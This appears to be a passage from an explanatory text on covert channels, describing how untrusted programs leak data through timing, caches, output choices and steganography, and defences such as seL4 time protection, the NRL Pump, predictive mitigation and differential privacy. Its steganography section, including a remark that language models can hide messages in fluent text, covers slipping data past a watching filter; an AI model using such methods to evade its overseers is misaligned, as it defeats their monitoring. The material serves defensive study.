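Richard Kemmerer's *shared resource matrix*, described in Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, is a method for finding channels before an attacker does. The analyst gives each attribute of a shared resource a row and each operation that a program can carry out a column. Each cell records whether the operation references the attribute (R), modifies it (M) or both. R includes any way the attribute affects what the program can observe.

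A small matrix for the customer's machine might look like this:

| Shared attribute | Open a file | Write to a file | Read memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a file is in use | R, M | R | – |
| Free disk space | – | R, M | – |
| Contents of the cache | R, M | R, M | R, M |

A row is a possible channel if the tax program can perform an operation marked M and the vendor's program can perform one marked R. The first row is the file-lock leak, and the second is the disk-quota leak that Millen heard about after finishing his proof. A timing channel also requires that the two programs share a time reference and that the sender can control the changes.

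The analyst doesn't have to think of each attack separately, but the method covers only the attributes on the list. An analyst who worked from a description of the operating system would leave out the third row, the cache, because it is part of the hardware. Processor makers also don't publish everything about their designs. Maurice and colleagues noted that Intel had stopped documenting how its caches choose which data to evict. Even if the analyst includes the cache, every cell in its row contains both letters, because every operation uses it. The analyst can then see from the matrix that a channel exists, but not how to close it.

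### Taking away the clock

In 1975, two years after Lampson's note, Steven Lipner proposed closing timing channels by giving each program a *virtual time* that depends only on its own activities. The clock for the vendor's program might advance one tick per instruction. A read from memory would then appear to take as long as a read from the cache, so the vendor's program could not detect whether the tax program had pushed its data out of the cache.

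Lipner himself doubted that this could work completely, because users can tell time without the system. If the vendor's program sends a message after every thousand reads, someone elsewhere can time the messages with an ordinary clock. The system would have to control when results leave the machine as well as what its programs can measure. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels would slow a system down unreasonably and might well be impossible where programs share physical resources.

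Some systems use a weaker version of his idea, making their clocks less precise or adding random delays. This can slow an attacker down, but a receiver can average many repeated measurements. Error correction also helps the receiver, as the results from Amazon's cloud show. *Spectre is here to stay* concludes that leaks through speculative execution may affect any processor that speculates, regardless of its timers' resolution.

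### Separating what programs share

Cryptographic programmers protect secrets with *constant-time* code, which never uses a secret to decide which instructions to run or which addresses to read. Its running time and cache use therefore don't depend on the secret. This protects honest programs from side channels, but it doesn't stop a tax program from leaking data if its vendor wants it to. Speculative execution can undermine this protection even in honest programs, because the processor may briefly run instructions in an order the programmer never intended.

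An operating system can protect against dishonest programs too if it keeps them from affecting each other through shared hardware. It can partition a resource that programs use at the same time, so that each gets its own part. If programs take turns, it can flush the resource between turns, erasing everything the last program left behind.

Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues combined the two methods in *time protection*, which they built in 2019 for seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The system gives each security domain its own copy of the kernel and chooses memory addresses so that programs from different domains use different sets in the shared cache. When a domain's turn ends, the system flushes the smaller caches and other memories that belong to a single core.

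The flush can also leak information, because it takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed amount of time has passed before it starts the next program. This is a form of Lampson's enforcement, applied only when the processor switches between domains. In Ge and colleagues' benchmarks on x86 and Arm processors, the slowdown averaged a few per cent.

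Time protection depends on hardware that can flush everything, but on the processors that Ge and colleagues tested, some of the state used for predictions survived the flush and still carried a signal. The processors also could not strictly partition the memory bus, so programs running at the same time on different cores could still signal by competing for it. Heiser's group has asked manufacturers to state in their specifications which parts of a processor can be partitioned or flushed by software. After Spectre, Kocher and colleagues similarly asked for a common understanding of what a processor may leak.

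Hardware may need only small changes to help close timing channels. In 2021 Nils Wistoff, Heiser and colleagues added a single flush instruction to a simple open-source processor. Used with seL4, the instruction closed all five timing channels they tested and needed very little extra circuitry. However, their processor runs instructions in order, while the processors in cloud data centres are far more complex and have more state to flush.

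Customers who can't wait for new processors can avoid sharing existing ones. Ristenpart and colleagues thought this was the only unconditional defence then available against attacks between virtual machines. They proposed that cloud companies let customers pay for machines that run only their own programs and those of people they trust. With good planning, each customer would pay for at most one partly empty machine of each type. Amazon has since offered dedicated machines at extra cost.

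## How is a leak measured, and can its rate be limited?

A customer who must share hardware has to accept some leakage through it. Lampson suggested limiting this leakage instead of eliminating it. That requires a way to measure how much information a channel carries, a decision about how much is tolerable, and a mechanism that keeps the channel below that amount whatever the confined program does.

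### Capacity

Claude Shannon's information theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty about a symbol X is its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over the values x that the symbol can take. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss that always lands heads has none. Let X be the symbol that the tax program sends and Y the symbol that the vendor's program receives. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen Y, and the difference,

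I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

is the information that gets through in one use of the channel. The channel's capacity is the largest value of I(X; Y) that the sender can reach by varying how often it uses each symbol. Shannon proved that codes exist for sending data at any rate below capacity with as few errors as the sender likes, and that no code does this above capacity.

Suppose the tax program signals through the cache, and noise from other programs makes the vendor's program misread 40% of the bits, zeros and ones alike. The channel's capacity is then 1 − H(0.4) bits per use, where H(0.4), the entropy of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, is about 0.971. That leaves 0.029 bits per use. At 100 uses a second, the channel can carry 2.9 bits per second, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 88 seconds.

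With a simple repetition code, the tax program sends each bit 101 times to counter the noise, and the vendor's program takes the majority value. That value is wrong only about 2% of the time, and sending the key takes a little over four minutes. Better codes remove the remaining errors and bring the time close to 88 seconds.

More noise slows the leak. If the vendor's program misreads 49% of the bits, leaking the key takes about two and a half hours. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the received bit is independent of the one the tax program sent.

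In a timing channel, some symbols take longer to send than others, so capacity per use is not very informative. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, divide by time instead:

C = max I(X; Y) / E(T),

where E(T) is the average time per symbol. A defender can therefore lower the capacity by making symbols take longer or by adding noise.

### One guess at a PIN

Capacity describes a channel that a sender uses many times. A thief may need only one lucky guess, and for that case researchers often use *min-entropy leakage*. Let V be the probability that the thief's best single guess at the secret is right. The leakage is

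log₂ (V after the observation / V before it).

Suppose a thief tries one number against a random four-digit PIN and sees whether the machine accepts it. The answer is almost always no, so it carries only about 0.0015 bits of Shannon information. Before the attempt, the thief had a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the PIN. Afterwards, he either knows it or can rule out one number, so his overall chance doubles to 2 in 10,000. That doubling is a min-entropy leakage of one bit.

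Shannon information is useful for estimating how long it takes to send a secret through many uses of a channel, and min-entropy leakage for estimating how much a single observation helps someone who gets one guess. A failed attempt at a PIN leaks one bit by the second measure, but the thief's chance of guessing the PIN is still tiny because it was tiny to begin with.

Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage can rank programs in opposite orders. Suppose two programs each hold a random 64-bit key. The first prints the whole key if the last three bits are all zero and otherwise prints nothing. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first leaks less by Shannon's measure, about 8.2 bits compared with 9, but more by min-entropy, about 61 bits compared with 9. It reveals the entire key one time in eight, while someone who has seen the second program's output still has 55 bits to guess.

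When every value of the secret is equally likely and the program is deterministic, the min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs the program can produce. This logarithm is also an upper limit on the Shannon information leaked. A designer who can count everything an observer might see can therefore bound both measures.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in August 1983. The department adopted them as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center. The section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three rates:

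- A channel that carries more than 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem appropriate to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device normally produced output.
- A channel that carries less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because such channels are deeply ingrained in a system's design and slowing them further could be very expensive.
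- Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a significant leak and respond.

The last two rates look small until one works out what they release.

| Rate | Nine-digit taxpayer number | 256-bit key | Total in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1.08 megabytes |
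| 1 bit per second | 30 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 10.8 kilobytes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 1.08 kilobytes |

At the acceptable rate, a program could send a few pages of text every day. An administrator who reviewed the audit record each morning would find that the program had sent the taxpayer number long before. Auditing also requires the system to detect that the channel is in use, and a program that signals through the cache makes no request for the system to record.

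Millen points out that the thresholds were only guidelines and that the figure of 100 bits per second came from the teletypes of the time. When he wrote in 1999, nearly unavoidable hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second. The cache channel that Maurice and colleagues later ran in Amazon's cloud was more than 3,600 times as fast as the Orange Book's "high" rate. Millen also doubted the lower threshold, since a customer's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

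### Why a low rate does not protect a short secret

Moskowitz and Kang made this objection mathematically precise. They also complained that the Orange Book used "bandwidth" to mean capacity, when engineers already used the word for the range of frequencies in a continuous signal. More seriously, they pointed out that capacity is a limit a channel approaches over a very long time, so it may be a poor measure of what leaks in the first few seconds.

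They describe a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. It still delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, a four-digit PIN, which needs 14 bits, leaks in about 16 seconds, while a 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

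Another, starker example of theirs is a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but the taxpayer number would have leaked before anyone could measure the noise.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The designer specifies how many bits a covert message may contain, how quickly it may get out, and how accurately the receiver may read it. A ten-bit leak that is tolerable over a week may be intolerable in a second, and a badly garbled message may do no harm. They suggested tightening the criterion for more sensitive data, but gave no thresholds. Choosing thresholds is harder than choosing a single rate, because the designer has to know what the secrets are and how short a useful piece of one could be.

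### What delay and noise cost

The simplest limiter Millen had seen was a setting that added a certain number of milliseconds to every system call. If a channel needs one call per bit, a one-second delay limits it to one bit per second, but also limits every legitimate program to one call per second.

Using noise to limit a leak has a similar drawback. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database that keeps copies of its less secret data at several higher levels of secrecy. When a user with low clearance asks to change an item, users at the higher levels vote, and the change goes through only if they all accept. A hostile program at one of those levels can send a 1 by rejecting the change and a 0 by accepting it. The 1 always arrives correctly, but a 0 turns into a 1 if anyone else rejects the change.

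The system can interfere with this channel by making users reject changes at random. Suppose thirteen other users at the higher levels each reject a change with probability p. Without a hostile program, the person asking and the user the program would have controlled also reject with probability p, so a change takes an average of 1 / (1 − p)¹⁵ attempts to succeed.

| Chance that each user rejects | Capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts for an honest change |
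|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Honest users bear this burden whether or not anyone is leaking. Later designs tried to avoid that, either by interfering only with clocks or by slowing a program down only when its own timing varied.

### Fuzzy time

Wei-Ming Hu, at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed *fuzzy time* for the VAX security kernel, a hypervisor for the company's VAX computers. One channel it had to address runs through the memory bus. Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, gives its speed as more than 1,000 bits per second.

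Fuzzy time leaves the bus alone and interferes with the receiver's ability to time anything:

1. The kernel gives programs a clock that ticks at random intervals, 20 milliseconds apart on average.
2. It holds back everything else that could serve as a clock, such as arriving data or a signal that a disk has finished its work.
3. At the next tick, it delivers everything that has built up since the last one.

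The intervals have to be random. If the ticks were regular, a program could count the instructions it completed between an event and the next tick and calculate exactly when the event happened.

Each held-back event waits at least 10 milliseconds on average, which mainly slows programs that use disks and networks heavily. Computation that needs no outside events can continue between ticks.

Fuzzy time slows the channel but does not close it. Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system with the VAX kernel's average interval and predicted a remaining channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per tick. That is about fifty times the rate the Orange Book considered acceptable. He suggested closing or reducing the channel with further measures, including a redesigned scheduler, the part of the system that decides which program runs next. Gray noted that the capacity of the bus channel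 under fuzzy time depends on assumptions about the environment, so no single figure applies to every installation.

The method works only if the receiver has no other clock, such as a counting thread on another core or the cycle counter built into x86 processors. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) explored how to take precise timers away from virtual machines under Xen, a widely used hypervisor. Another computer on the network can also have an accurate clock, as Lipner had warned, and Trostle's analysis included a network in which one machine did not use fuzzy time.

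### The NRL Pump

The *Pump*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), protects a single connection that carries data into the confinement, whereas fuzzy time affects a whole machine. For example, the vendor might send the tax program a series of updated tax tables. A data diode would let the tables in and nothing out, so the vendor could not tell whether a table had arrived or needed resending. If the tax program acknowledges each table, it can leak the customer's records by choosing when to send each acknowledgement.

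Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculate how much these acknowledgements can carry. Take the shortest possible acknowledgement time as one unit, and let a delay of one unit mean 0 and a delay of two units mean 1. A message that takes k units in total ends with either a short delay or a long one, so the number of possible messages is

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2).

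This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit of time. If the program may also use delays of three units, four units and so on without limit, the capacity rises to one bit per unit. With a unit of one millisecond, that is 1,000 bits per second.

The Pump stands between the two sides and breaks the direct link between their timing:

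1. The vendor sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer with room for n messages.
2. The Pump sends the vendor an acknowledgement of its own, after a random delay.
3. Separately, it passes the stored messages to the tax program and deletes each one when the program acknowledges it.
4. It keeps a moving average of how long the program took over its last m acknowledgements, and adjusts the random delay so that the vendor waits about equally long on average.

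The last step keeps the buffer from filling up. When the buffer is full, the vendor has to wait until the tax program removes a message, so the program again controls exactly when the acknowledgement arrives. When the buffer has room, one slow response by the program changes the moving average by only 1/m of the extra delay.

Kang and Moskowitz draw the random delay from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. If the random delay were capped at, say, 50 milliseconds, the tax program could hold an acknowledgement back for longer than that, and the vendor would recognise the signal with certainty.

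They conclude that the Pump reduces the worst-case capacity by a factor of n, provided that the moving average covers at least n acknowledgements. A buffer of 1,000 messages would reduce the 1,000 bits per second to one. They examine three ways of exploiting the Pump and calculate limits for two. For the third, in which the tax program signals through the moving average itself, they give only a qualitative argument that the same limit should hold, so the proof is incomplete.

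An honest program loses almost no throughput, because the vendor could not have sent messages faster than the program accepted them. A hostile program that delays its acknowledgements slows its own channel. The Pump also limits the leakage of short messages fairly well. One of the strategies for leaking them needs at least 2m + 1 time units for each symbol that arrives without noise, where m is the number of acknowledgements in the average. With m = 1,000 and a one-millisecond unit, each symbol takes about two seconds.

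The customer has to trust the Pump to send the vendor nothing except acknowledgements, which makes the Pump part of the trusted computing base. It also covers only this one connection, so the tax program can still put data in its bill or signal through the cache.

### Predictive mitigation

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, limit the timing of a program's outputs without looking inside the program. They place a *mitigator* between the program and the outside, which holds outputs back and releases them on a schedule. A simple version works like this:

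1. The mitigator predicts that the program will have an output ready every millisecond.
2. As long as an output is ready each time, the mitigator releases it exactly on schedule. Outputs that are ready early wait their turn.
3. If no output is ready, the prediction has failed. The mitigator doubles the interval and starts a new schedule.

An observer who knows the rule can predict every release except the failures, so the timing reveals only when the predictions failed.

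The number of failures grows very slowly. Measure time in units of the first interval. The first failure takes at least one unit, the next at least two more, the next four more, and so on, so m failures take at least 2ᵐ − 1 units. After time T there can have been at most log₂(T + 1) failures. Each one happened at one of at most T moments or has not happened yet, which gives T + 1 possibilities. The number of patterns that the observer might see is therefore at most T + 1 multiplied by itself log₂(T + 1) times, and the leak is at most

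(log₂(T + 1))² bits.

With a first interval of one millisecond, this comes to about 700 bits after a day and 1,200 after a year. A channel that leaks steadily at the Orange Book's acceptable rate would leak 86,400 bits in a day and more than 31 million in a year. Because the bound comes from counting the possible observations, it applies to min-entropy leakage as well as Shannon information.

Much of the leak can come early, however, and Moskowitz and Kang's objection applies in full. A hostile program can choose when the predictions fail. In this simple version, it could send a nine-digit taxpayer number in under four seconds by encoding it in the timing of the first four failures. Askarov, Zhang and Myers showed that mitigators of this general kind can keep the leak within any chosen bound, but a stricter bound means slower outputs.

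The mitigator delays honest programs that produce output at irregular intervals. After ten failures, outputs are more than a second apart, and the simple version never speeds up again. An honest program may fail just because it has to wait for a person to type the next question, so a practical mitigator needs better predictions than the simple version makes.

The bound assumes that the mitigator controls the timing of everything the observer receives. It doesn't limit leaks through the contents of the outputs, though Askarov, Zhang and Myers found that their mitigators combine well with information-flow control. It also doesn't cover a receiver on the same machine, who can time his own cache reads without waiting for any output. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025) studies programs that randomise their answers and running times together.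 This also protects only against an observer who sees just the answer and when it arrives.

Where no such bound applies, designers have to measure the leak rate. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on the seL4 kernel, one through the cache and one through the response times of encryption software, to see how much several countermeasures slowed them. Such measurements cover only known attacks, and a better attack may leak data faster.

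### Many programs at once

All these limits apply to one channel or one program at a time. If a thousand copies of the tax program run on separate machines and each leaks one bit per second, together they leak 1,000 bits per second, or 10.8 megabytes a day, even though each copy would meet the Orange Book's threshold. If they all hold the same 256-bit key, 256 of them can leak the whole key in one second by each sending a different bit.

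Noise does not prevent this. In the earlier example, a channel with 40% errors needed 88 seconds to carry the key. About ninety such channels in parallel could carry it in one second if the noise in each was independent.

A single program can also use several channels together. Browne observes in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* that analysts typically study channels one by one, which makes it hard to tell how thorough they have been. He calls a set of channels complete if together they can produce the maximum possible covert flow out of the system. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second each might leak up to 18 bits per second in total, although an evaluator who looked at each one separately would find them all acceptable.

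Programs that signal through the same disk or bus compete for it, so their combined leak rate can't exceed its capacity. For the same reason, Kang and Moskowitz treat a single sender and a single receiver as the worst case for one Pump. But if every program has its own Pump, the capacities add.

With predictive mitigation, an attacker can leak more by starting many programs than by running one for longer. The bound on one program's leakage rises from about 700 bits after the first day to about 1,200 by the end of the year. Every new program starts with a fresh schedule and can leak its first few dozen bits within seconds. An operator who starts a new virtual machine for every task, so that no data carries over, would therefore let the attacker start again under a new bound each time. To limit the total, the operator has to set one limit for each secret and apply it to the combined leakage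 of all programs that read that secret, including programs that run at different times or on different machines.

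## Can an untrusted program return an answer without hiding data in it?

The Pump and predictive mitigation limit what a program can send through timing, but the program can still hide data in its answer. The tax program has to return an amount. If the vendor can read that amount, perhaps because it files the return for the customer, the program can send other data through any freedom it has in choosing the number.

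### Counting the free choices

Suppose nobody checks the cents in the amount. The program can set them to any of 100 values, so each return can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Five returns are enough to leak a nine-digit taxpayer number.

A program that can choose freely among N acceptable outputs can hide log₂ N bits in its choice. When an output involves several independent choices, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add. For example, a tax return that lists twenty deductions in any order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, enough to hide 61 bits, or two taxpayer numbers. If the customer's own software sorts the list before it leaves her computer, the program can't use the order to send data.

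If she can recompute the amount and files the return only when the program's figure matches hers, the program can't vary the amount she files. That amount carries no information beyond what the correct figure reveals about her income. This is Lampson's masking rule with N equal to 1.

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, so a program can be useful even if the customer has to check its answer. A computer may need years to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can check them quickly, and there is only one right answer apart from the order of the factors. A tax return can have more than one right answer, because the rules may allow two ways of claiming an expense. Each such choice that the customer leaves to the program can carry another bit of hidden data.

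A missing return has to be counted among the outputs too, since a program can also leak by failing to finish.

### The prisoners' problem

The customer might instead look for hidden messages and block any output that contains one. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this problem using two accomplices in separate prison cells. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and he will stop the exchange if he suspects that they are planning an escape. An encrypted letter would make him suspicious, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look innocent. Hiding the existence of a message is called steganography. Here the tax program and its vendor are the prisoners, and the customer's output filter is the warden.

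Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a precise meaning to "looks innocent". Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The warden has a text and must decide which kind of sender wrote it. Cachin measures how well the message is hidden by the relative entropy of the two distributions,

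D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If the distributions are identical, D is zero and the hiding is perfect. Any test the warden uses will flag the same share of innocent texts as of texts with hidden messages, even if he has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the prisoners work.

Even when D is not zero, a warden whose test never flags an innocent text must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the texts that hide data. For D = 0.01 bits, that is 99.3%. But the values of D for independent texts add up. Over a thousand such texts, D reaches 10 bits and the minimum falls to about 0.1% of such series, so a sender who writes often enough may give himself away.

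Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if the distribution of innocent texts meets certain conditions. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfect schemes for sources with finite memory, in which each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones, and shows that some assumption about the source is necessary. Nobody knows the exact probability of every letter a person might write, so these results don't guarantee perfect hiding in ordinary prose. But the warden doesn't know these probabilities either, so it is hard for him to decide what looks suspicious.

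A real filter also has limited computing power. In *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, Backes and Cachin studied a warden with this limit who can send his own texts to the receiver and watch the response. They proved that any scheme that hides messages from him is also a secure public-key encryption system. Under a slightly weaker definition of security, they showed how to build a hiding scheme from a suitable encryption system whose ciphertexts look random, as long as the innocent texts are unpredictable enough. A filter that could reliably detect messages hidden this way would therefore break the encryption.

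Language models give a sender explicit probabilities for each next word, and researchers have used them to hide messages in fluent text.

### What an output filter can catch

Many organisations scan outgoing text for card numbers, taxpayer numbers or passages from confidential files. This can catch accidental leaks and programs that don't try to hide what they send. For example, a filter that recognised income fields might have caught the tracking pixels on the tax companies' pages, but a hostile program can disguise the data it sends.

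Encryption makes filtering harder. If the tax program opens an encrypted connection to an approved server, a filter on the network can examine only the size, timing and destination of the traffic. The operator can have the filter decrypt everything and encrypt it again, which makes the filter part of the trusted computing base. But if the program encrypted the data itself before sending it, the decrypted traffic will still look like random bytes, which could also be a compressed file or a harmless key.

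The operator can block any output that the filter cannot interpret, but this also blocks some legitimate files. A hostile program then has to hide its data in output the filter can interpret, which is the warden's problem again.

Even readable output may contain random values. An honest tax program might put a random twenty-digit reference number on each return, and a hostile one could put encrypted data there instead. With a perfect cipher, the encrypted numbers have the same distribution as the random ones, so D is zero and no filter can tell them apart, even though each number can carry up to 66 bits of hidden data. The customer can prevent this by having her own software choose the number.

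Rewriting an output can therefore protect her better than inspecting it. If the tax authority accepts whole dollars, dropping the cents removes all 6.6 bits they could carry. Inspection can miss a well-hidden message, but limiting the number of possible outputs limits how much an output can reveal, whatever encoding the program uses.

### Adding noise to the answer

Some answers are useful even if slightly wrong, which allows a different defence. *Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for running untrusted code on many people's records. In its example, a retailer lets an outside analyst count the orders placed on a certain day. The retailer is the caller. The analyst wrote the code and gets the result, so he may also be the receiver of a leak. His code might report a million orders if a particular customer is in the database and none if she isn't.

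Airavat divides the work like MapReduce, a framework for processing large amounts of data on many machines. The analyst's code, called the mapper, processes each record and outputs numbers. The analyst also picks a trusted reducer from a short list. The reducer combines the numbers, for example by adding them up, and then adds random noise to the result. An operating system with mandatory access control prevents the mapper from sending data out through files or the network.

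The result starts with the labels of all the data that went into it. If the data's owner allows it, Airavat removes the owner's label when the computation satisfies *differential privacy*, which means that any one person's data has little effect on the probability of any result. Formally, let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let F be the randomised computation. Then F is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

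Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7. With ε = 0.1, the maximum factor is about 1.1. The definition makes no assumption about what the analyst already knows. It also gives Airavat a mathematical condition for deciding when to declassify a result. Earlier systems left that decision to whoever wrote the declassifier.

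The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the answer. Airavat cannot work this out from arbitrary code, so it requires the analyst to declare the range of his mapper's outputs. In the retailer's case, each customer has one record and can order at most 25 items a day, so he declares a range of 0 to 25. One record can then change the total by at most 25, and the reducer adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale

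25 / ε.

With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 25, or about 35 items, and it stays within 75 items 95% of the time. A typical error is about 0.1% of the total if 10,000 customers ordered 30,000 items, but it is larger than the total if ten customers ordered 30 items, which makes the answer useless.

If the mapper outputs 1,000 when it finds Alice's record, Airavat replaces that number with one inside the range, such as 12.5. The strongest signal the mapper can send about her is therefore 25 if her record is present and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the analyst knows everyone else's orders and initially thinks Alice is as likely to be in the database as not. With ε = 1, the noisy total lets him guess correctly about 70% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times as large, and he guesses correctly 52% of the time.

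The range has to cover all the data belonging to the person the retailer wants to protect. If a customer can make ten purchases a day of up to 25 items each, the range is 0 to 250 and the noise is ten times as large as before. An honest analyst who declares too narrow a range gets a distorted answer and no warning, because a warning would reveal something about the data.

Asking repeatedly would let the analyst average out the noise. The retailer therefore sets a *privacy budget*, and each answer subtracts its ε from that budget. A budget of 1 allows ten answers at ε = 0.1. Some limit is unavoidable, because Roy and colleagues cite Dinur and Nissim's result that a number of queries proportional to the size of a data set can be enough to reconstruct all of it. Because the budget applies to the data, an attacker cannot get more of it by starting new copies of the program.

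Airavat also removes the mapper's other choices. The analyst must say in advance how many results he wants and for which items. Airavat always returns the items in sorted order, with a noisy number for each, even if the mapper produced none. The analyst can ask how many iPods and pens the retailer sold, but he cannot have untrusted code list the best-selling products, because a hostile mapper could encode a customer's data in the names it returns.

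In tests on Amazon's cloud, Airavat's running times were within 32% of those of an unprotected MapReduce system. Its users have to trust the cloud provider, the operating system, a modified Java runtime and the reducers, but not the mapper.

Differential privacy protects individual records, so it does not hide a secret that many records share. Suppose each of 10,000 records contains the same confidential wholesale price. The mapper could output 25 for every record if the price is above ten dollars, and 0 otherwise. The total would be 250,000 or 0, and noise of 35 would not obscure the difference.

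### Leaks around the answer

The noise applies only to the number the analyst receives, but he can also observe how long it takes to arrive and whether the system answers at all. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) showed how an analyst could use hostile queries to learn private data this way from Airavat and from PINQ, a similar system built on the programming language C#. In the paper's running example, the analyst wants to know whether John Doe has watched adult films.

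| Attack | What the query does if it finds the record | PINQ | Airavat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Pauses, so the answer arrives late | Leaks | Leaks |
| Shared state | Sets a variable that changes the output for all later records | Leaks | Blocks the change, but the refusal leaks |
| Privacy budget | Runs a further query that uses up some of the budget | Leaks | Safe |

Airavat is safe from the budget attack because it deducts the amount a query will use from the privacy budget before the query starts. However, if a mapper tries to change a shared variable, Airavat withholds the whole result as "not differentially private". If the mapper is written to try this only when it finds John Doe's record, the analyst can infer from a refusal that the record is present.

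Airavat's designers acknowledged the timing leak but considered its bandwidth very low. Haeberlen and colleagues accepted that such a leak might be tolerable if analysts were careless but not malicious. With a malicious analyst, even a one-bit leak is too much if it reveals what John Doe watched.

A limit on how long the code may run does not solve the problem, because the code can also signal by finishing early. Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz that closes the three channels as follows:

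1. Analysts write their queries in a special language without shared variables, so the code for one row of the database cannot affect the code for another.
2. A type checker works out the privacy cost before the query runs, so the deduction from the budget does not depend on the data.
3. Fuzz gives the code for each row exactly the same amount of time. If the code finishes early, Fuzz waits. If the time runs out, Fuzz stops the code and uses a default value that the analyst supplied with the query.

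The default value does not create another channel. A person's row can change only its own contribution to the total, and the default lies within the range that the noise already covers. Stopping the whole query instead would reveal that some row had run out of time. An honest analyst can avoid defaults by testing the query on made-up data and allowing a little more time than it needs.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested five hostile queries. On an unprotected system, the presence of the targeted record changed the running time by more than a second in four cases and by six milliseconds in the fifth. On Fuzz, the difference was less than a microsecond in all five. Three honest queries took between 2.5 and 6.8 times as long on Fuzz as on the unprotected system, mostly because of the time Fuzz spent waiting. The running time still reveals the number of rows, which Fuzz treats as public. The protection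 also depends on the analyst being on another machine and unable to observe the processor's cache.

Fuzz controlled how long the analyst's code took, but not how long its own arithmetic took. Processors can be very slow at calculations with *subnormal* numbers, which are extremely close to zero. On one Intel processor, a multiplication that normally took four clock cycles took more than 200 with a subnormal number. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues exploited this with queries that returned chosen values for each row. The time Fuzz's trusted code took to process the results varied measurably with those values, which broke Fuzz's privacy guarantee. The researchers wrote a replacement arithmetic library designed to take the same time for all values.

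The noise can also leak data. The theory assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. Andrysco and colleagues cite Mironov's finding that because of this rounding, the last digits of a noisy result could reveal sensitive data in Fuzz and several other systems. Other researchers proposed drawing the noise only from discrete values that computers can represent exactly. According to *Are We There Yet?* (2021), implementations of this remedy leak information through timing. The time taken to draw the noise predicts its size, so an analyst who can measure that time can estimate the noise and subtract it.

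An ordinary database underneath the privacy system can also leak data. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes attacks on Chorus, a differential-privacy system that Uber released as open source. The attacks exploited the database's optimisations so that the running time, or whether an error occurred, depended on the data. They recovered millions of values perfectly with a privacy budget below ε = 1. Differential privacy's guarantee, like a proof of noninterference, covers only the observations in its model.

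### Sending the answer only to the customer

Adding noise doesn't help someone who wants her own tax calculated. If her bill could be anything from 0 to 100,000 dollars, noise for ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 141,000 dollars. Haeberlen and colleagues make the same point with a query that counts the patients named John Doe who are over 40, where enough noise to hide his age makes the answer useless.

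A customer's own data doesn't need to be kept secret from her. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) relies on this for services such as tax preparation, where the vendor's code runs on a machine that the customer doesn't control. Ryoan returns the answer only to her, over an encrypted connection. The program can hide any data in the answer, but the vendor never receives it unless she passes it on.

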